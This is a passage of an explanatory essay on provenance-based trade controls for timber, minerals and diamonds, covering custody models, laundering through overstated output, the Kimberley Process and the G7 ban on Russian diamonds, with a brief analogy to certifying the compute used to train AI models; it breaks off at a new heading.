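# Chain-of-custody trade controls for timber, conflict minerals and diamonds, and what they teach about certifying the compute behind AI models

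## How trade controls based on origin work

Some trade rules depend on a good's provenance, meaning where it came from and how people obtained or made it. A government may allow timber imports but ban timber that loggers cut without a permit. It may let companies buy tin ore but require them to find out whether armed groups profited from it. Unlike with most product rules, such as a limit on lead in paint, testing a good seldom settles whether it complies with a provenance rule. A legal and an illegal plank can come from the same species in the same forest, and two sacks of ore can be indistinguishable even if a militia taxed only one of them.

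*Chain of custody* (2020), from the international standards body ISO, distinguishes the features of a product from the features of its production. Some features of production leave a mark in the product, as when a mill grinds wood, but others normally do not. ISO's examples of the second kind include sustainable production, the absence of child labour and the identity of the first company to process the material. Most of the rules in the timber, mineral and diamond trades concern features that leave no mark.

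A customs officer therefore has to rely on records. The chain of custody is the record of everyone who held a good, from its origin to its present owner. Each holder uses it to pass a claim about the good to the next, but passing on a false claim doesn't make it true. ISO warns that having such a system does not, on its own, support any claim about the conditions of production. Someone still has to establish those conditions at the mine or in the forest.

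AI models raise the same difficulty. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that can be copied like any other file, and the weights do not show which chips trained the model or who owned them. A rule based on those facts would also need records, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chip registry and a chain of custody to provide them.

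### Who must prove what to whom

Lawmakers have used three main designs: government certificates, bans backed by penalties, and duties on companies to investigate or disclose. In practice, these differ in who has the burden of proof and in what happens when there is no proof either way.

Under a certificate scheme, the exporting government vouches for the goods to the importing government. The model case is the *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), under which each participating government should ensure that a certificate accompanies every export of rough diamonds. The trader has to satisfy the authority at home. The officer at the port of entry then checks that the certificate is genuine and matches the shipment, without needing to know anything about the mine. This makes border checks simple, but the importing country has to trust another state's controls. *Why the Kimberley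 Process is not the answer to today’s mineral governance*, a critique by the Belgian research group IPIS and several campaigning organisations, objects that member states have no independent data for judging the basis of each other's certificates, and that governments have a strong interest in defending the certificates they issue. IPIS is not neutral, because it argues for a rival approach, but the incentive it describes follows from the scheme's design, since a government that admits to a bad certificate casts doubt on its own exports.

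Under a ban backed by penalties, the importing state must prove that the goods are illegal. The US Lacey Act, which dates from 1900, makes it an offence to import or trade in animal or plant specimens that someone has already taken, possessed, transported or sold in breach of another law, including a foreign one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Lacey Act Offenses* (2025), prosecutors must prove the underlying breach beyond reasonable doubt, but no court needs to have ruled on it already. The penalty depends largely on what the defendant knew. An importer who knew that the goods were illegal faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. One who did not know, but would have with due care, faces up to one year and $100,000. To seize the goods through civil forfeiture, the government only has to show that they are more likely than not to be illegal.

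No document guarantees an importer protection from liability under this design. The Forest Legality Initiative, which publishes guidance on timber law, notes that only actual legality counts, so a private certificate cannot "prove" that illegally harvested wood was legal. A certificate may still help the importer argue that it took care. Prosecution is difficult because the prosecutor must prove what happened in a forest abroad, perhaps years earlier, and the witnesses and permits are there too.

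Due diligence is a buyer's duty to investigate its supply chain and act on the risks it finds, and the burden of proof is on the company. The EU's deforestation regulation, which begins to apply on 30 December 2026, covers wood, soy, cocoa, palm oil and several other commodities. The company that first places such goods on the EU market must collect the coordinates of every plot of land that produced them, assess the risk of a breach, and file a statement before it sells them. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, adds that the company must verify the coordinates and be able to prove them correct. If suppliers will not provide the information, the company must not sell the goods. Amendments made in December 2025 reduced the duties of buyers further down the chain, who now mainly have to collect reference numbers, as the EU Agri-food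 Platform's *EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR)* (2026) explains.

A disclosure rule is milder. The company must investigate and publish what it finds, but the sale is legal whatever the findings. The US rules on conflict minerals take this form, and investors and customers decide how to react.

These designs treat missing evidence very differently. If nobody can establish where a load of timber came from, a Lacey Act prosecution fails and the importer keeps its profit, whereas the EU regulation blocks the sale. Under a certificate scheme, the question may never come up at the border if the certificate is valid. Real laws combine the designs. The Lacey Act's test of due care gives importers a reason to investigate, and the EU regulation also bans goods from recently deforested land outright.

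### Four ways of keeping track

Whichever design a legislator picks, goods rarely travel straight from the source to the final buyer. Traders pool them, ships carry them in bulk, and smelters and mills process them. A custody model is a rule about what may mix along the way and what a seller may then claim. ISEAL's *Chain of custody models and definitions* (2016), a reference guide from the umbrella body for sustainability standards, describes four: identity preservation, segregation, mass balance and certificate trading, which most people call book and claim. (ISO counts five, because it treats blending in known proportions as a model of its own. ISEAL files that under mass balance.)

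Under identity preservation, each lot is kept apart from every other lot, including other certified ones, so the seller can name the mine, farm or forest it came from. This is the most informative model but usually the most awkward to run, because every source needs its own storage and paperwork at each stage.

Segregation keeps certified goods physically separate from all others but lets certified goods from different sources mix. The seller of a sack of ore can claim that all of it is certified, and perhaps name a country or region, but cannot tell which mine each grain came from.

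The EU regulation requires at least segregation. Soy from several hundred plots may share a silo if every plot complies and the importer lists them all. If one of those plots lost its forest after 2020, the European Commission treats the whole batch as non-compliant. An importer that sells part of a silo's contents must list every plot whose soy entered since the silo was last empty, not just enough plots to match the tonnage sold. If the silo never empties and releases its contents in the order they arrived, the Commission accepts a list that covers previous deliveries up to at least twice the silo's capacity. The importer is responsible for all the listed plots, including those whose soy it did not sell.

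Mass balance allows certified and uncertified goods to mix, as long as no more leaves as certified than entered as certified. The company balances its account over a set period, normally no longer than a year. A phrase such as "sourced from certified farms" means that the company bought a matching quantity of certified goods, but the item itself may contain none of them. ISEAL gives the example of a group of three factories that together buy one-third certified material. One factory receives only uncertified deliveries, but its products carry the same "33%" label as the rest. ISEAL also notes that auditing gets weaker as the unit of account grows from a single batch to a site and then to a group of sites.

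The mass balance part of ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026) keeps one physical tie by barring a company from passing certified status to another company without also delivering goods.

Book and claim removes that tie as well. A producer receives certificates for its certified output and sells them separately, while the goods enter the general market unmarked. ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026) gives renewable electricity as an example of this model, since nobody can direct particular electrons through a shared grid. Whoever buys and retires a certificate holds the sole right to claim that quantity, so two companies cannot both take credit for it. But nobody can learn anything from the claim about the goods the company actually used, and ISO's *Chain of custody* (2025), a final draft of the same text, rules the model out for tracing the safety of food or medicines.

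The choice of model depends on what a scheme is for. Mass balance and book and claim can work well for paying responsible producers more, because the money reaches them wherever the goods end up. Both fail if the aim is to keep forbidden goods out of a market, because those goods can still arrive under someone else's paperwork or under none. The Commission bars mass balance for this reason. A scheme also cannot switch to a stricter model later in the chain. ISEAL points out that goods cannot be reconnected to their records once the two are separated, so a shipment can move from segregation to mass balance but not back.

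### Sixty tonnes and forty tonnes

Suppose that a trader takes in 60 tonnes of certified ore and 40 tonnes of uncertified ore, and sells all 100 tonnes.

| Custody model | What the trader may do with the ore | What it may sell as certified |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Keep each mine's ore in its own lot | 60 t, with the mine named on each lot |
| Segregation | Pool the certified ore, and keep the other 40 t apart | 60 t, all of it from certified mines |
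| Mass balance | Tip everything into one heap | Any 60 t from the heap |
| Book and claim | Tip everything into one heap | Nothing, unless it also buys certificates; 60 t if it buys the mines' 60 t of certificates |

Segregation and mass balance both let the trader sell 60 tonnes as certified. Under segregation, all 60 tonnes come from certified mines. Under mass balance, if the heap is evenly mixed, the customer who pays for certified ore gets 36 tonnes from certified mines and 24 tonnes from elsewhere. The customer who buys the other 40 tonnes as ordinary ore gets 24 tonnes from certified mines, without knowing it, and 16 tonnes from elsewhere. If the trader has kept track of the proportions, it could instead label the whole heap "60% certified", but it may not also sell 60 tonnes as certified.

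If a worker accidentally mixes the two heaps, a trader under segregation can no longer sell any of the material as certified, but a trader under mass balance can still sell the same amount as certified.

When a material is processed, an auditor also has to know the conversion rate to check the account. If a smelter gets one tonne of metal from two tonnes of ore, 60 tonnes of certified ore allow it to claim 30 tonnes of metal as certified.

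### How forbidden goods get clean papers

Laundering means giving goods of forbidden origin the papers or identity of permitted ones. Launderers can use forgery, but a less conspicuous method uses genuine papers and requires only a false number recorded at the source.

Suppose a certified mine digs 60 tonnes of ore a year but declares 100. The certifying body sees only the declaration, so it issues tags or certificates for 100 tonnes. The mine uses 60 tonnes' worth on its own ore and has 40 tonnes' worth left over. Smugglers bring in 40 tonnes from a militia-controlled mine, the operator bags it under the spare tags or certificates, and a trader buys all 100 tonnes as certified ore.

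From then on, the trader records 100 tonnes in and 100 tonnes out. It may run a strict segregation system, with locked stores and separate lorries, and an auditor who inspects it will find no fault, even though two-fifths of the certified ore is smuggled. Identity preservation doesn't solve the problem, because it records the wrong mine for those 40 tonnes. Under mass balance, customers are told that they may receive uncertified material, whereas here every buyer after the mine believes that all 100 tonnes are clean.

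The amount that can be laundered through a mine equals its declared output minus its real output. A licensed mine that has stopped digging can therefore be worth more to smugglers than a busy one, since its whole quota is spare. To find the gap, someone has to estimate real output independently of the paperwork, for example by surveying the pit, or by counting the miners and weighing what they bring up.

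Processors can create the same gap by reporting a false conversion rate. A sawmill that gets 50 cubic metres of boards from 100 cubic metres of legal logs, but reports 60, can sell 10 cubic metres of boards from illegal logs as legal. Its log purchases and sales will still agree. To detect this, an auditor would need to know what yield is plausible for that species and those saws.

This trick affects each legal design differently. When a government bases a certificate on the mine's declaration, the certificate is authentic, so the goods pass the border check. A prosecutor who relies on a ban has to show that the goods were illegal, which is hard once they are mixed with legal ones. The Lacey Act partly avoids this problem by making it an offence to knowingly make a false record for plants or wildlife in foreign or interstate trade. The Congressional Research Service explains that the goods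 named in the record need not be illegal, so overstating a harvest can be a crime even if nobody can identify the smuggled logs.

Due diligence requires the buyer to consider whether a source could have produced the quantity supplied. The European Commission expects importers to weigh the risk that suppliers have mixed in goods of unknown origin. Plot coordinates help both importers and inspectors judge that risk, because a known area of land can yield only a limited amount of soy or timber. Surface area is a much less useful guide to a mine's output, and the buyer may be several trades away from anyone who has seen the mine.

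## The Kimberley Process for rough diamonds

The Kimberley Process, the government certificate scheme for rough diamonds, grew out of the wars of the 1990s in Angola, Sierra Leone and Liberia, where rebel groups sold diamonds to pay for their campaigns.

Geology made it easy for armed groups to profit from diamonds. Binzel, Fehr and Link (2024) explain in *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?* that primary diamonds are still in their host rock, so companies need deep mines and a lot of capital to extract them. Rivers have carried alluvial diamonds far from that rock, and individual diggers can find them with simple tools. An armed group that holds a riverbed can rob or tax the diggers and carry the proceeds away in a pocket.

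The UN Security Council first tried certificates for single countries. In 1998 it banned trade in Angolan diamonds unless a certificate showed that they came from government-held areas, and it imposed similar sanctions on Sierra Leone two years later. Rebels got around both by smuggling stones into neighbouring countries that required no certificate of origin.

A workable scheme therefore had to cover nearly every country in the trade. South Africa, Botswana and Namibia called the first meeting in May 2000, in the South African mining town of Kimberley. The industry, which feared a consumer boycott, took part through the newly founded World Diamond Council. According to the KP Civil Society Coalition's *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015), the three parties are governments, industry and civil society, but only the governments can make decisions. They adopted the certification scheme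 in November 2002 and officially launched it in January 2003. The scheme is not a treaty, so each member has to put the rules into its own law.

### One parcel from the river to London

Suppose that diggers in Sierra Leone find some stones and a dealer wants to sell them in London. The common rules have the least control over the first stage, from the river to the export office. Under the founding text, *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, each country should have internal controls designed to keep conflict diamonds out of its exports, but it largely chooses those controls itself. The text only encourages governments to license every mine and digger, to register buyers, and to make dealers keep records of their purchases and sales for five years. How well anyone can trace the stones to a particular riverbed therefore depends on Sierra Leone's own laws and officials.

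The exporter then takes the parcel to the government's exporting authority. Since 2015 the exporter has had to declare, in whatever form the government chooses, that the stones are not conflict diamonds. The authority validates a numbered certificate that gives the carat weight, the value in dollars, the number of parcels, the exporter and importer, and the dates of issue and expiry. It also gives the country of origin if all the stones come from one country, but it need not name a mine. Officials seal the stones in a tamper-resistant container with the certificate inside or attached, and the rules encourage them to email the details ahead to the importing authority.

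Under the British guidance *Conflict Diamonds and the Kimberley Process*, the importer makes a declaration to customs when a parcel arrives, and officers may open the container and examine the stones. If everything is in order, they release the parcel, and the Government Diamond Office sends Sierra Leone a formal confirmation of import, which should repeat at least the certificate number, the number of parcels and the carat weight. Customs may seize a parcel that arrives with broken seals or without a valid certificate.

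These steps protect well against theft, swapping or topping up in transit, because the exporting country learns what arrived. Forgery is still a problem, and the Kimberley Process has warned traders about fake certificates purporting to come from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Angola, Malaysia and Ghana. Officers have no standard certificate design to learn because, according to the World Diamond Council, the UN resolution behind the scheme was deliberately vague and many countries designed their own.

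The last control is a comparison of trade and production statistics. Governments should publish their imports, exports and number of certificates every quarter, and their production twice a year. Over time, a country cannot honestly export more than it mines, imports and takes out of stock. Its recorded exports to another country should also roughly match that country's recorded imports from it. These comparisons can reveal false information in the papers even when every certificate is genuine. But each government calculates production by its own methods, so one that overstates its output also hides any excess exports.

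### Parcels of mixed origin

Many stones pass through a trading hub before they are cut, and dealers there mix stones from several countries. The Kimberley rules do not require the certificate for a mixed parcel to give a country of origin. IPIS and its co-signatories complain about this omission and say that hubs can issue such certificates without limit.

The Kimberley Process uses the segregation model of custody rather than identity preservation. Its certificate shows the parcel's "country of provenance", which means only the last member to export it. An Angolan stone that a dealer re-exports from Dubai therefore has the United Arab Emirates as its country of provenance.

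Re-export also depends on earlier checks, because the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002) requires an exporter to provide conclusive evidence that the stones entered the EU lawfully. Authorities may accept a signed declaration if the exporter belongs to an approved trade organisation. If investigators later discover that one country's certificates were false, they will struggle to find its stones among the mixed parcels. The controls end once a diamond is cut and polished.

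### Membership, reviews and vetoes

The scheme's main power is its rule that members should not import rough diamonds from non-members or export to them. A country that stays out loses most of its legal market, which made membership attractive from the start. Fourteen African countries, including all the major exporters, were among the first to take part. By mid-2004 the scheme had 45 member countries, which accounted for 98% of the world trade. It now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, with the EU and its member states counting as one participant.

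Supervision is much weaker. At its launch, the scheme had no regular way to check whether members' controls worked, and the peer review members added in October 2003 was voluntary. Under the founding text, other members may send a review mission if there are credible signs of serious non-compliance, but only if the country concerned consents. Members and observers are also expected to keep compliance matters confidential.

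The results are patchy. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition, the scheme's own civil society observer, complained in its closing remarks to the 2025 annual meeting, *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a visit and that many visits had become box-ticking exercises. Some members also do not file annual reports. The latest official count, given in IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026), is 54 annual reports for 2025 and six finalised review reports.

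Members decide by consensus, which means a decision passes only if no participant objects (Crouse 2023, *Critical “Loupe” Holes*). This applies to rule changes, and in practice it also makes it very hard to act against a member with allies. The coalition expects that any attempt to label a member's stones as conflict diamonds would now be vetoed.

### The Republic of Congo in 2004

The scheme did act firmly in its second year. The Republic of Congo, the smaller of the two Congos, joined in 2003. Global Witness, a campaigning group that had helped expose the trade in conflict diamonds, pointed out that the country was admitted because it had passed the right regulations, and that no one had tested how it enforced them.

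The country's exports then proved far larger than its production. Africa Confidential's *Caught out* (2004) put production at about 50,000 carats a year and exports at between four and five million. A review mission visited in May and June 2004 with the government's consent. It put exports at 5.2 million carats a year, about 100 times estimated production, and concluded that virtually all the exported diamonds had been smuggled in from neighbouring countries. *Congo Suspended From World* (Balint-Kurti, 2004) reported from the mission's confidential findings that officials had routed the stones through Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates to avoid stricter checks in Antwerp. The stones were declared in Switzerland at an average of 98 cents a carat, when the average market price was $75.90.

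The government denied everything but could not explain where the diamonds came from, and the scheme's chair removed it from the list of members in July. The government called its removal "arbitrary".

This was a success for the statistics, but an easy one, because the country produced almost no diamonds among which to hide the smuggled stones. A country that mined 20 million carats a year could add half a million smuggled carats to its exports, an increase of only 2.5%, which a good season might explain.

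The expulsion also showed the limits of the trade ban, since two countries outside the scheme can still trade with each other legally. Global Witness (2005) found that Lebanese customs had recorded $156 million of rough diamonds from the Republic of Congo. Lebanon was also outside the scheme, having been suspended in March 2004 for failing to pass the necessary law. Diamond World's *Republic of Congo readmitted into KP* reports that the other members later readmitted the country after it persuaded them that it had tightened its controls.

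### Did certification reduce fighting?

The best evidence that the scheme reduced armed conflict comes from Binzel and her colleagues. They divided Africa into 10,128 squares, each about 55 kilometres across at the equator, and used geology and river courses to identify 689 where alluvial diamonds were likely. They used likely deposits rather than actual mines because fighting affects where people mine and records of small-scale mining are poor. They then recorded whether each square had at least one battle in each year from 1997 to 2013.

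Before the scheme, 8.6% of the diamond squares had a battle in an average year, compared with 3.6% of the others. The study took the change in the diamond squares' share since 2001 and subtracted the change in the other squares' share. This removes lasting differences between places and any trend that all of Africa shared. On this measure, the yearly chance of a battle in a diamond square was 5.5 percentage points lower in 2002–2005 and 6.5 to 7.2 points lower in the next two four-year periods.

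The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone both ended in 2002, before the scheme officially started, and peace there could have produced much of the drop by itself. The study counts 2002 as the first year of treatment because governments had already been asked to begin issuing certificates. With both countries excluded, the early effect shrank by about half and was significant only at the 10% level. The later effects were 4.0 and 4.5 points and statistically much more certain.

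Two other tests support the result. The first compares diamond squares with other squares in the same country and year, which removes the effect of a national peace deal to the extent that it calmed the whole country equally. The estimates were still 4.5 points for 2002–2005 and 3.7 for 2006–2009. The second uses places suitable for alluvial gold, which the scheme does not cover, and there was no similar fall in fighting there. If diggers' areas in general had become more peaceful, fighting should have fallen in the gold areas too.

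This is fairly strong evidence that something specific to alluvial diamond areas reduced fighting after 2001. It is weaker evidence that certificates were the cause, since the design cannot rule out other changes aimed at those areas, such as the arrival of troops or peacekeepers. The paper suggests that strict enforcement may matter less than whether governments can keep rebel stones out of the formal market, by formal or informal means. Earlier research was mixed, with one cited study finding a reduction and another finding no substantial effect, although the second concentrated on industrial mines.

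The study also covers only battles between organised armed groups. Its main figures exclude shootings of unarmed miners by soldiers and anything that happened after 2013.

### Are conflict diamonds under 1% of the trade?

Supporters often say that conflict diamonds now make up less than 1% of the world diamond trade. Crouse gives the scheme's own estimate as 99.8% "conflict-free".

The founding text defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance conflict aimed at undermining legitimate governments. The claim is plausible under that definition. Members have recognised only two cases since 2003, Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic. IPIS and its co-signatories, who are severe critics, estimate that hundreds of thousands of carats from the two countries entered the market despite embargoes. India alone imported about 106 million carats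 of rough diamonds in 2025, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). Even if all the embargoed stones had entered the market in one year, they would have weighed less than 1% of India's 2025 imports.

But the figure depends almost entirely on how conflict diamonds are defined. In EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), a spokesperson for the EU's diplomatic service described Russian stones as "blood diamonds" that fund the war against Ukraine, and put them at around a third of world production. Counting diamonds that finance a government's war of aggression would therefore raise the share from under 1% to over 30%.

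The official figure also cannot include rebel stones that were certified as clean. Even a small share of world trade can be a large income for a militia.

### Embargoes on Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic

When members do recognise a country's stones as conflict diamonds, their only tool is an embargo, which stops legal exports but not mining. Smugglers can still take the stones across the border and pass them off as a neighbouring country's, as Angolan rebels did to evade the UN sanctions of 1998.

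Côte d'Ivoire came under embargo in the mid-2000s, when rebels held its diamond areas. IPIS and its co-signatories found that Kimberley Process members stopped only a few shipments from that country and the Central African Republic.

The second case, in the Central African Republic, lasted much longer. In 2013 the Seleka, a coalition of rebel groups, overthrew the government, and that June the Kimberley Process banned the country's diamond exports. IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic* describes how members partly relaxed the ban in 2016, after constitutional rule returned. A district could export again if the government controlled it, rebels did not interfere, people could move safely and officials could trace the stones. Eight districts in the south-west qualified by 2019. That year, after traders complained of delays, members also replaced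 advance approval of each export with notification and later checks. Most mining areas remained under embargo until November 2024.

Another report, IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*, draws on interviews with miners, traders and officials about the embargo's effects. It concludes that the embargo often hurt small-scale miners more than armed groups. Traders paid less for stones of doubtful origin, smuggling increased, and many miners moved to gold, which was not under sanctions and became an important source of money for armed groups. Falling diamond prices also drove people to gold, so the embargo was only part of the cause. Interviews cannot show how much rebels would have earned without the embargo.

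The decision to lift the embargo was also political. Russia first put it on the agenda when it chaired the scheme around 2020. At the time, Russia's Wagner mercenaries were fighting for the Central African government and were involved in the country's diamond trade. The United Arab Emirates pushed harder as chair in 2024. Members had announced a review mission in 2019 but postponed it because of the danger, and it took place in September 2024. IPIS argues that the debate largely left out UN and NGO reports of continuing insecurity in mining areas. In the week of the decision, the UN Security Council extended its peacekeeping mission because armed groups still threatened the country.

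Reopening the trade created a new opportunity for laundering. Legal exports should rise as districts reopen, so a sudden increase is no longer suspicious in itself. IPIS warns that traders could bring in foreign stones, including sanctioned Russian ones, and export them as Central African with genuine certificates.

### Marange, and why two founders left

In late 2008, soldiers and police drove informal miners off the Marange diamond fields in eastern Zimbabwe and killed many of them. Because the killers were government forces rather than rebels, the stones were not conflict diamonds under the Kimberley definition. Members restricted exports from Marange for a time because of its poor controls, but allowed them to resume in 2011.

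Global Witness, which had been among the first to document the role of diamonds in Angola's war, left the scheme that year and dismissed it as "little more than a smokescreen" for governments that wanted to look active. IMPACT, a Canadian organisation, followed in 2017. Under its earlier name, Partnership Africa Canada, it had exposed the trade in Sierra Leone. In a critique it later signed with IPIS, IMPACT objected that companies in the trade do not have to undergo independent audits or publish what they find, and that shops use the certificate as an ethical seal of approval, which the scheme's controls cannot support.

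The two departures matter because these groups had supplied much of the original evidence. Other campaigners stayed and still attend as non-voting observers.

### Why the definition has not changed

The narrow definition reflects the scheme's origins as a response by governments to UN resolutions about rebel movements. The preamble calls for full respect for state sovereignty, and few governments would have joined a scheme that let others judge their armies and police. IPIS and its co-signatories describe the 2003 rules as a temporary compromise that members were supposed to improve. But any change needs consensus, so governments whose own conduct a wider definition might cover can block it.

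Members came close to reforming the definition of conflict diamonds in 2019, after a three-year review, but failed. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the World Diamond Council's president told them that another failure was "not an option". They then spent three more years on a new text. *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform* (2025) describes a proposal that would have covered violence by militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private military companies and other non-state actors, but not by governments' own forces.

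The proposal failed in Dubai in November 2025. According to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*, Western countries wanted to include state forces, while many African producers argued that this would politicise the scheme and undermine sovereignty. The World Diamond Council blamed a small group that wanted the scheme to deal with state decisions and national security. The civil society coalition disputed this, saying vetoes had come from all sides.

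Both accounts could be true. The industry's text would have protected many miners from violence that the current definition doesn't cover, and those who insisted on including state forces helped block that text. But the coalition had a point when it called the exception for states cynical, because being shot by a soldier is as harmful as being shot by a militiaman.

A year later, in New Delhi, the council's new president, Ronnie VanderLinden, asked for an immediate decision instead of another review. The meeting closed on 4 December 2026 without one. IDEX Online reported that members could not even agree on whether to acknowledge concerns about Russian diamonds. They adopted four administrative decisions, on the secretariat's funding and budget and on the choice of chair and vice-chair. Ghana takes the chair for 2027 with the dispute unresolved.

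### The case for the scheme

Members and the industry judge the scheme mainly by its original purpose. VanderLinden reminded delegates in New Delhi that armed groups in Sierra Leone had once funded a war with diamonds, and that governments, companies and campaigners had managed to agree on a response. India, the chair for 2026 and the largest importer of rough diamonds, presented the scheme to the UN as a way to keep natural resources out of the hands of terrorist groups (IANS, *World's largest importer of uncut diamonds*, 2026). The results for armed conflict partly support this defence, but they do not show how much the certificates contributed.

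They also point to the money that a legal trade brings to producing countries. VanderLinden said diamond income could pay for schools, hospitals and roads in Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Angola. Binzel and her colleagues note that official exports from producing countries rose significantly under the scheme. Governments can tax those exports but not smuggled stones, though higher revenue does not guarantee that mining communities benefit.

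The strongest argument for leaving the definition narrow is that nearly every diamond-trading country accepts it. The ban on trade with non-members is a serious threat only while most of the market belongs to the scheme, and a definition that covered state violence might drive out large producers or the countries that buy from them. But keeping everyone in means the scheme cannot act against a powerful member, so governments that wanted to shut out Russian diamonds had to impose their own sanctions.

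## The G7 and EU ban on Russian diamonds

Russia mines more diamonds than any other country. In 2025 it produced 31.5 million carats, about 32% of world output, worth $2.72 billion, according to Kimberley Process figures cited in EUalive's *EU criticises Kimberley Process paralysis over Russian diamonds after New Delhi plenary* (2026). After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, governments that wanted to cut off this income could not use Kimberley certificates to do so. The scheme's definition of conflict diamonds does not cover Russian stones, so Russia can certify its own exports. Certificates for mixed parcels also could not reliably identify Russian stones for a separate ban.

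At the 2026 meeting in New Delhi, Ukraine tried to put the use of diamonds to fund armed conflict on the agenda, but failed. An EU spokesperson afterwards called it "untenable" that the scheme remained "paralysed by Russia and its allies".

### How Russian stones became Indian

The United States banned imports of non-industrial diamonds of Russian origin in March 2022. But under US customs rules, a good substantially transformed in a second country takes that country's origin. The trade magazine JCK pointed to a 2019 ruling that stones mined in Botswana but cut and polished in India were Indian. By the same reasoning, a Russian stone polished in Surat, India's main cutting centre, counted as Indian.

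This gap mattered more than the ban. Alrosa, Russia's state-controlled mining company, earned only $8.3 million from direct US sales in 2021, according to the trade publication Rapaport. Most of its rough diamonds that reached the US went through firms in India and Belgium. India cuts and polishes more than 90% of the world's diamonds, according to the Indian government.

Some US buyers went further than the law required. Jeffay described in *US diamond sanctions bite in India* how Surat manufacturers complained that American clients were threatening to drop them if they sold any Russian polished stones. Bates concluded in *Are the Russian diamond sanctions working?* that the early measures had seriously hampered Alrosa's sales despite the gap, though he warned that reliable information was scarce.

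The US closed the gap in law in December 2023 with an executive order covering diamonds mined wholly or partly in Russia, even if they had since been transformed in another country, according to the Cargo Systems Messaging Service customs notice *CSMS # 61912001*. Earlier that month, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had agreed to introduce such bans in stages.

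### The phases of the ban

The timetable below is the EU's and comes mostly from the European Commission's *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2025). The US and the UK used the same dates and sizes for stones processed in third countries. A carat is 0.2 grams.

| From | What the EU bans or requires |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | Ban on diamonds and diamond jewellery that originate in Russia, or that come from or through it |
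| 1 March 2024 | Ban on Russian natural stones of 1 carat or more processed in a third country |
| 1 September 2024 | The same ban from 0.5 carats, now including synthetic stones |
| 1 March 2025 | Kimberley certificates for rough stones must name every country of mining |
| 24 April 2026 | Importers of polished stones of 0.5 carats or more must provide a due-diligence statement |

The size limit applies to a stone's weight at import, so a 0.8-carat Russian rough stone that an Indian workshop cuts to 0.4 carats can enter the EU legally. DCLA Laboratory (2025) wrote that Russia was thought to be still exporting 40% of its output because those stones were too small for the ban or of industrial quality. It gave no basis for the figure, so this is only a rough indication.

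Jewellery is another gap. The EU planned to start banning jewellery made in third countries with Russian stones in September 2024, but postponed the ban and has set no new date. According to the UK government's *Guidance on third country processed Russian diamonds measures*, a ring set with Russian stones outside Russia may enter the UK, but if someone in another country removes the stones, the UK bans any loose stone of 0.5 carats or more.

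### Rough stones go through Antwerp

Rough stones of 0.5 carats or more that enter the EU must go to the Diamond Office in Antwerp, which is part of Belgium's economy ministry. A single checkpoint was practical because Belgium already handled 99.99% of the EU's rough imports. Officials check the papers and inspect the stones, then issue a G7 certificate, a 35-digit number on the import declaration, and store it in a registry. Traders can use the certificate as evidence of non-Russian origin in other G7 countries, and they don't have to resubmit the stones to the office if they re-import them.

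The requirement to name every country of mining closes a gap in the Kimberley rules, and the EU could impose it without the consent of Kimberley members. The only exceptions are stones that already have a G7 certificate or qualify as old stock. But the list on a mixed parcel's certificate is only as accurate as the hub's records. If a dealer slips Russian stones into a parcel labelled as Angolan and Botswanan, the papers will look normal in Antwerp.

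### Tracing a stone through the cutting workshop

The main gap in the record for polished stones is the cutting and polishing stage. Kimberley Process certificates cover a diamond only until it is cut, and the importer's statement comes after it has been polished.

Suppose a workshop in Surat buys 1,000 carats of rough diamonds from Botswana and 1,000 carats from Russia, and loses half the weight in cutting. If it keeps the two lots apart, it has 500 carats of polished stones that it can sell in Europe and 500 that it must sell elsewhere. If it mixes them, it cannot use its records to sort the 1,000 polished carats by origin. The workshop can also lie about the yield, as the sawmill could with its logs, and report 600 carats from the Botswanan lot. It can then pass off 100 carats of Russian stones as Botswanan, and an inspector who sees only the finished stones and their invoices cannot detect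 it.

The EU originally planned a much stronger check. Rapaport's *EU Delays Traceability Rules, Requires Specific Mining Origin on Certs* (2025) says the aim was to link certified rough diamonds to the polished stones cut from them. An inspector could then compare each polished stone with a known piece of rough. De Beers, a large mining company, already had a digital system called Tracr that registers each stone as it is mined, but Securing Industry reported that no single platform was ready for the whole industry.

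The G7 promised a system for certifying rough diamonds by September 2024, National Jeweler noted. The EU postponed its own deadline for mandatory tracing to March 2025 and then, for polished stones, to January 2026. In December 2025 the Commission said the rule needed changing because countries were asking for different kinds of evidence. The Council of the European Union then settled for traceability evidence that includes a due-diligence statement, in *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026). The Commission's guidance had already asked importers for that statement from 1 January.

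The importer declares that the stones were not mined or produced in Russia, and that it has taken reasonable steps to verify this and to keep stones of unknown origin apart from traceable ones, though much of the mixing happens in workshops that the importer does not run. Supporting evidence can include a G7 certificate, the original Kimberley certificate, data from a tracing platform or an attestation from the seller. A spokesperson for the Antwerp World Diamond Centre (AWDC), the local trade body, told JCK that importers should keep the email that proves they asked their supplier.

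AWDC's *Quick step-by-step plan* calls this an "effort obligation" and not a "result obligation", so an importer who asked sensible questions and got a false answer may have done enough, even if the stone is Russian. AWDC's *UPDATE Spotchecks by the FPS Economy on imports of polished diamonds* says Belgian officials began random checks on 4 May 2026 and carry them out before customs clearance, so they can hold a shipment until the importer provides the missing documents. These checks can catch an importer who made no enquiries, but probably not a supplier who lies consistently.

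If a rule depends on where a stone was mined, someone has to record the mine before the first cut. That record then has to stay with the stone, or at least its batch, through the workshop. If nobody recorded the mine while the rough stone was still identifiable, asking the final importer more questions cannot recover that information.

### Stones already in stock

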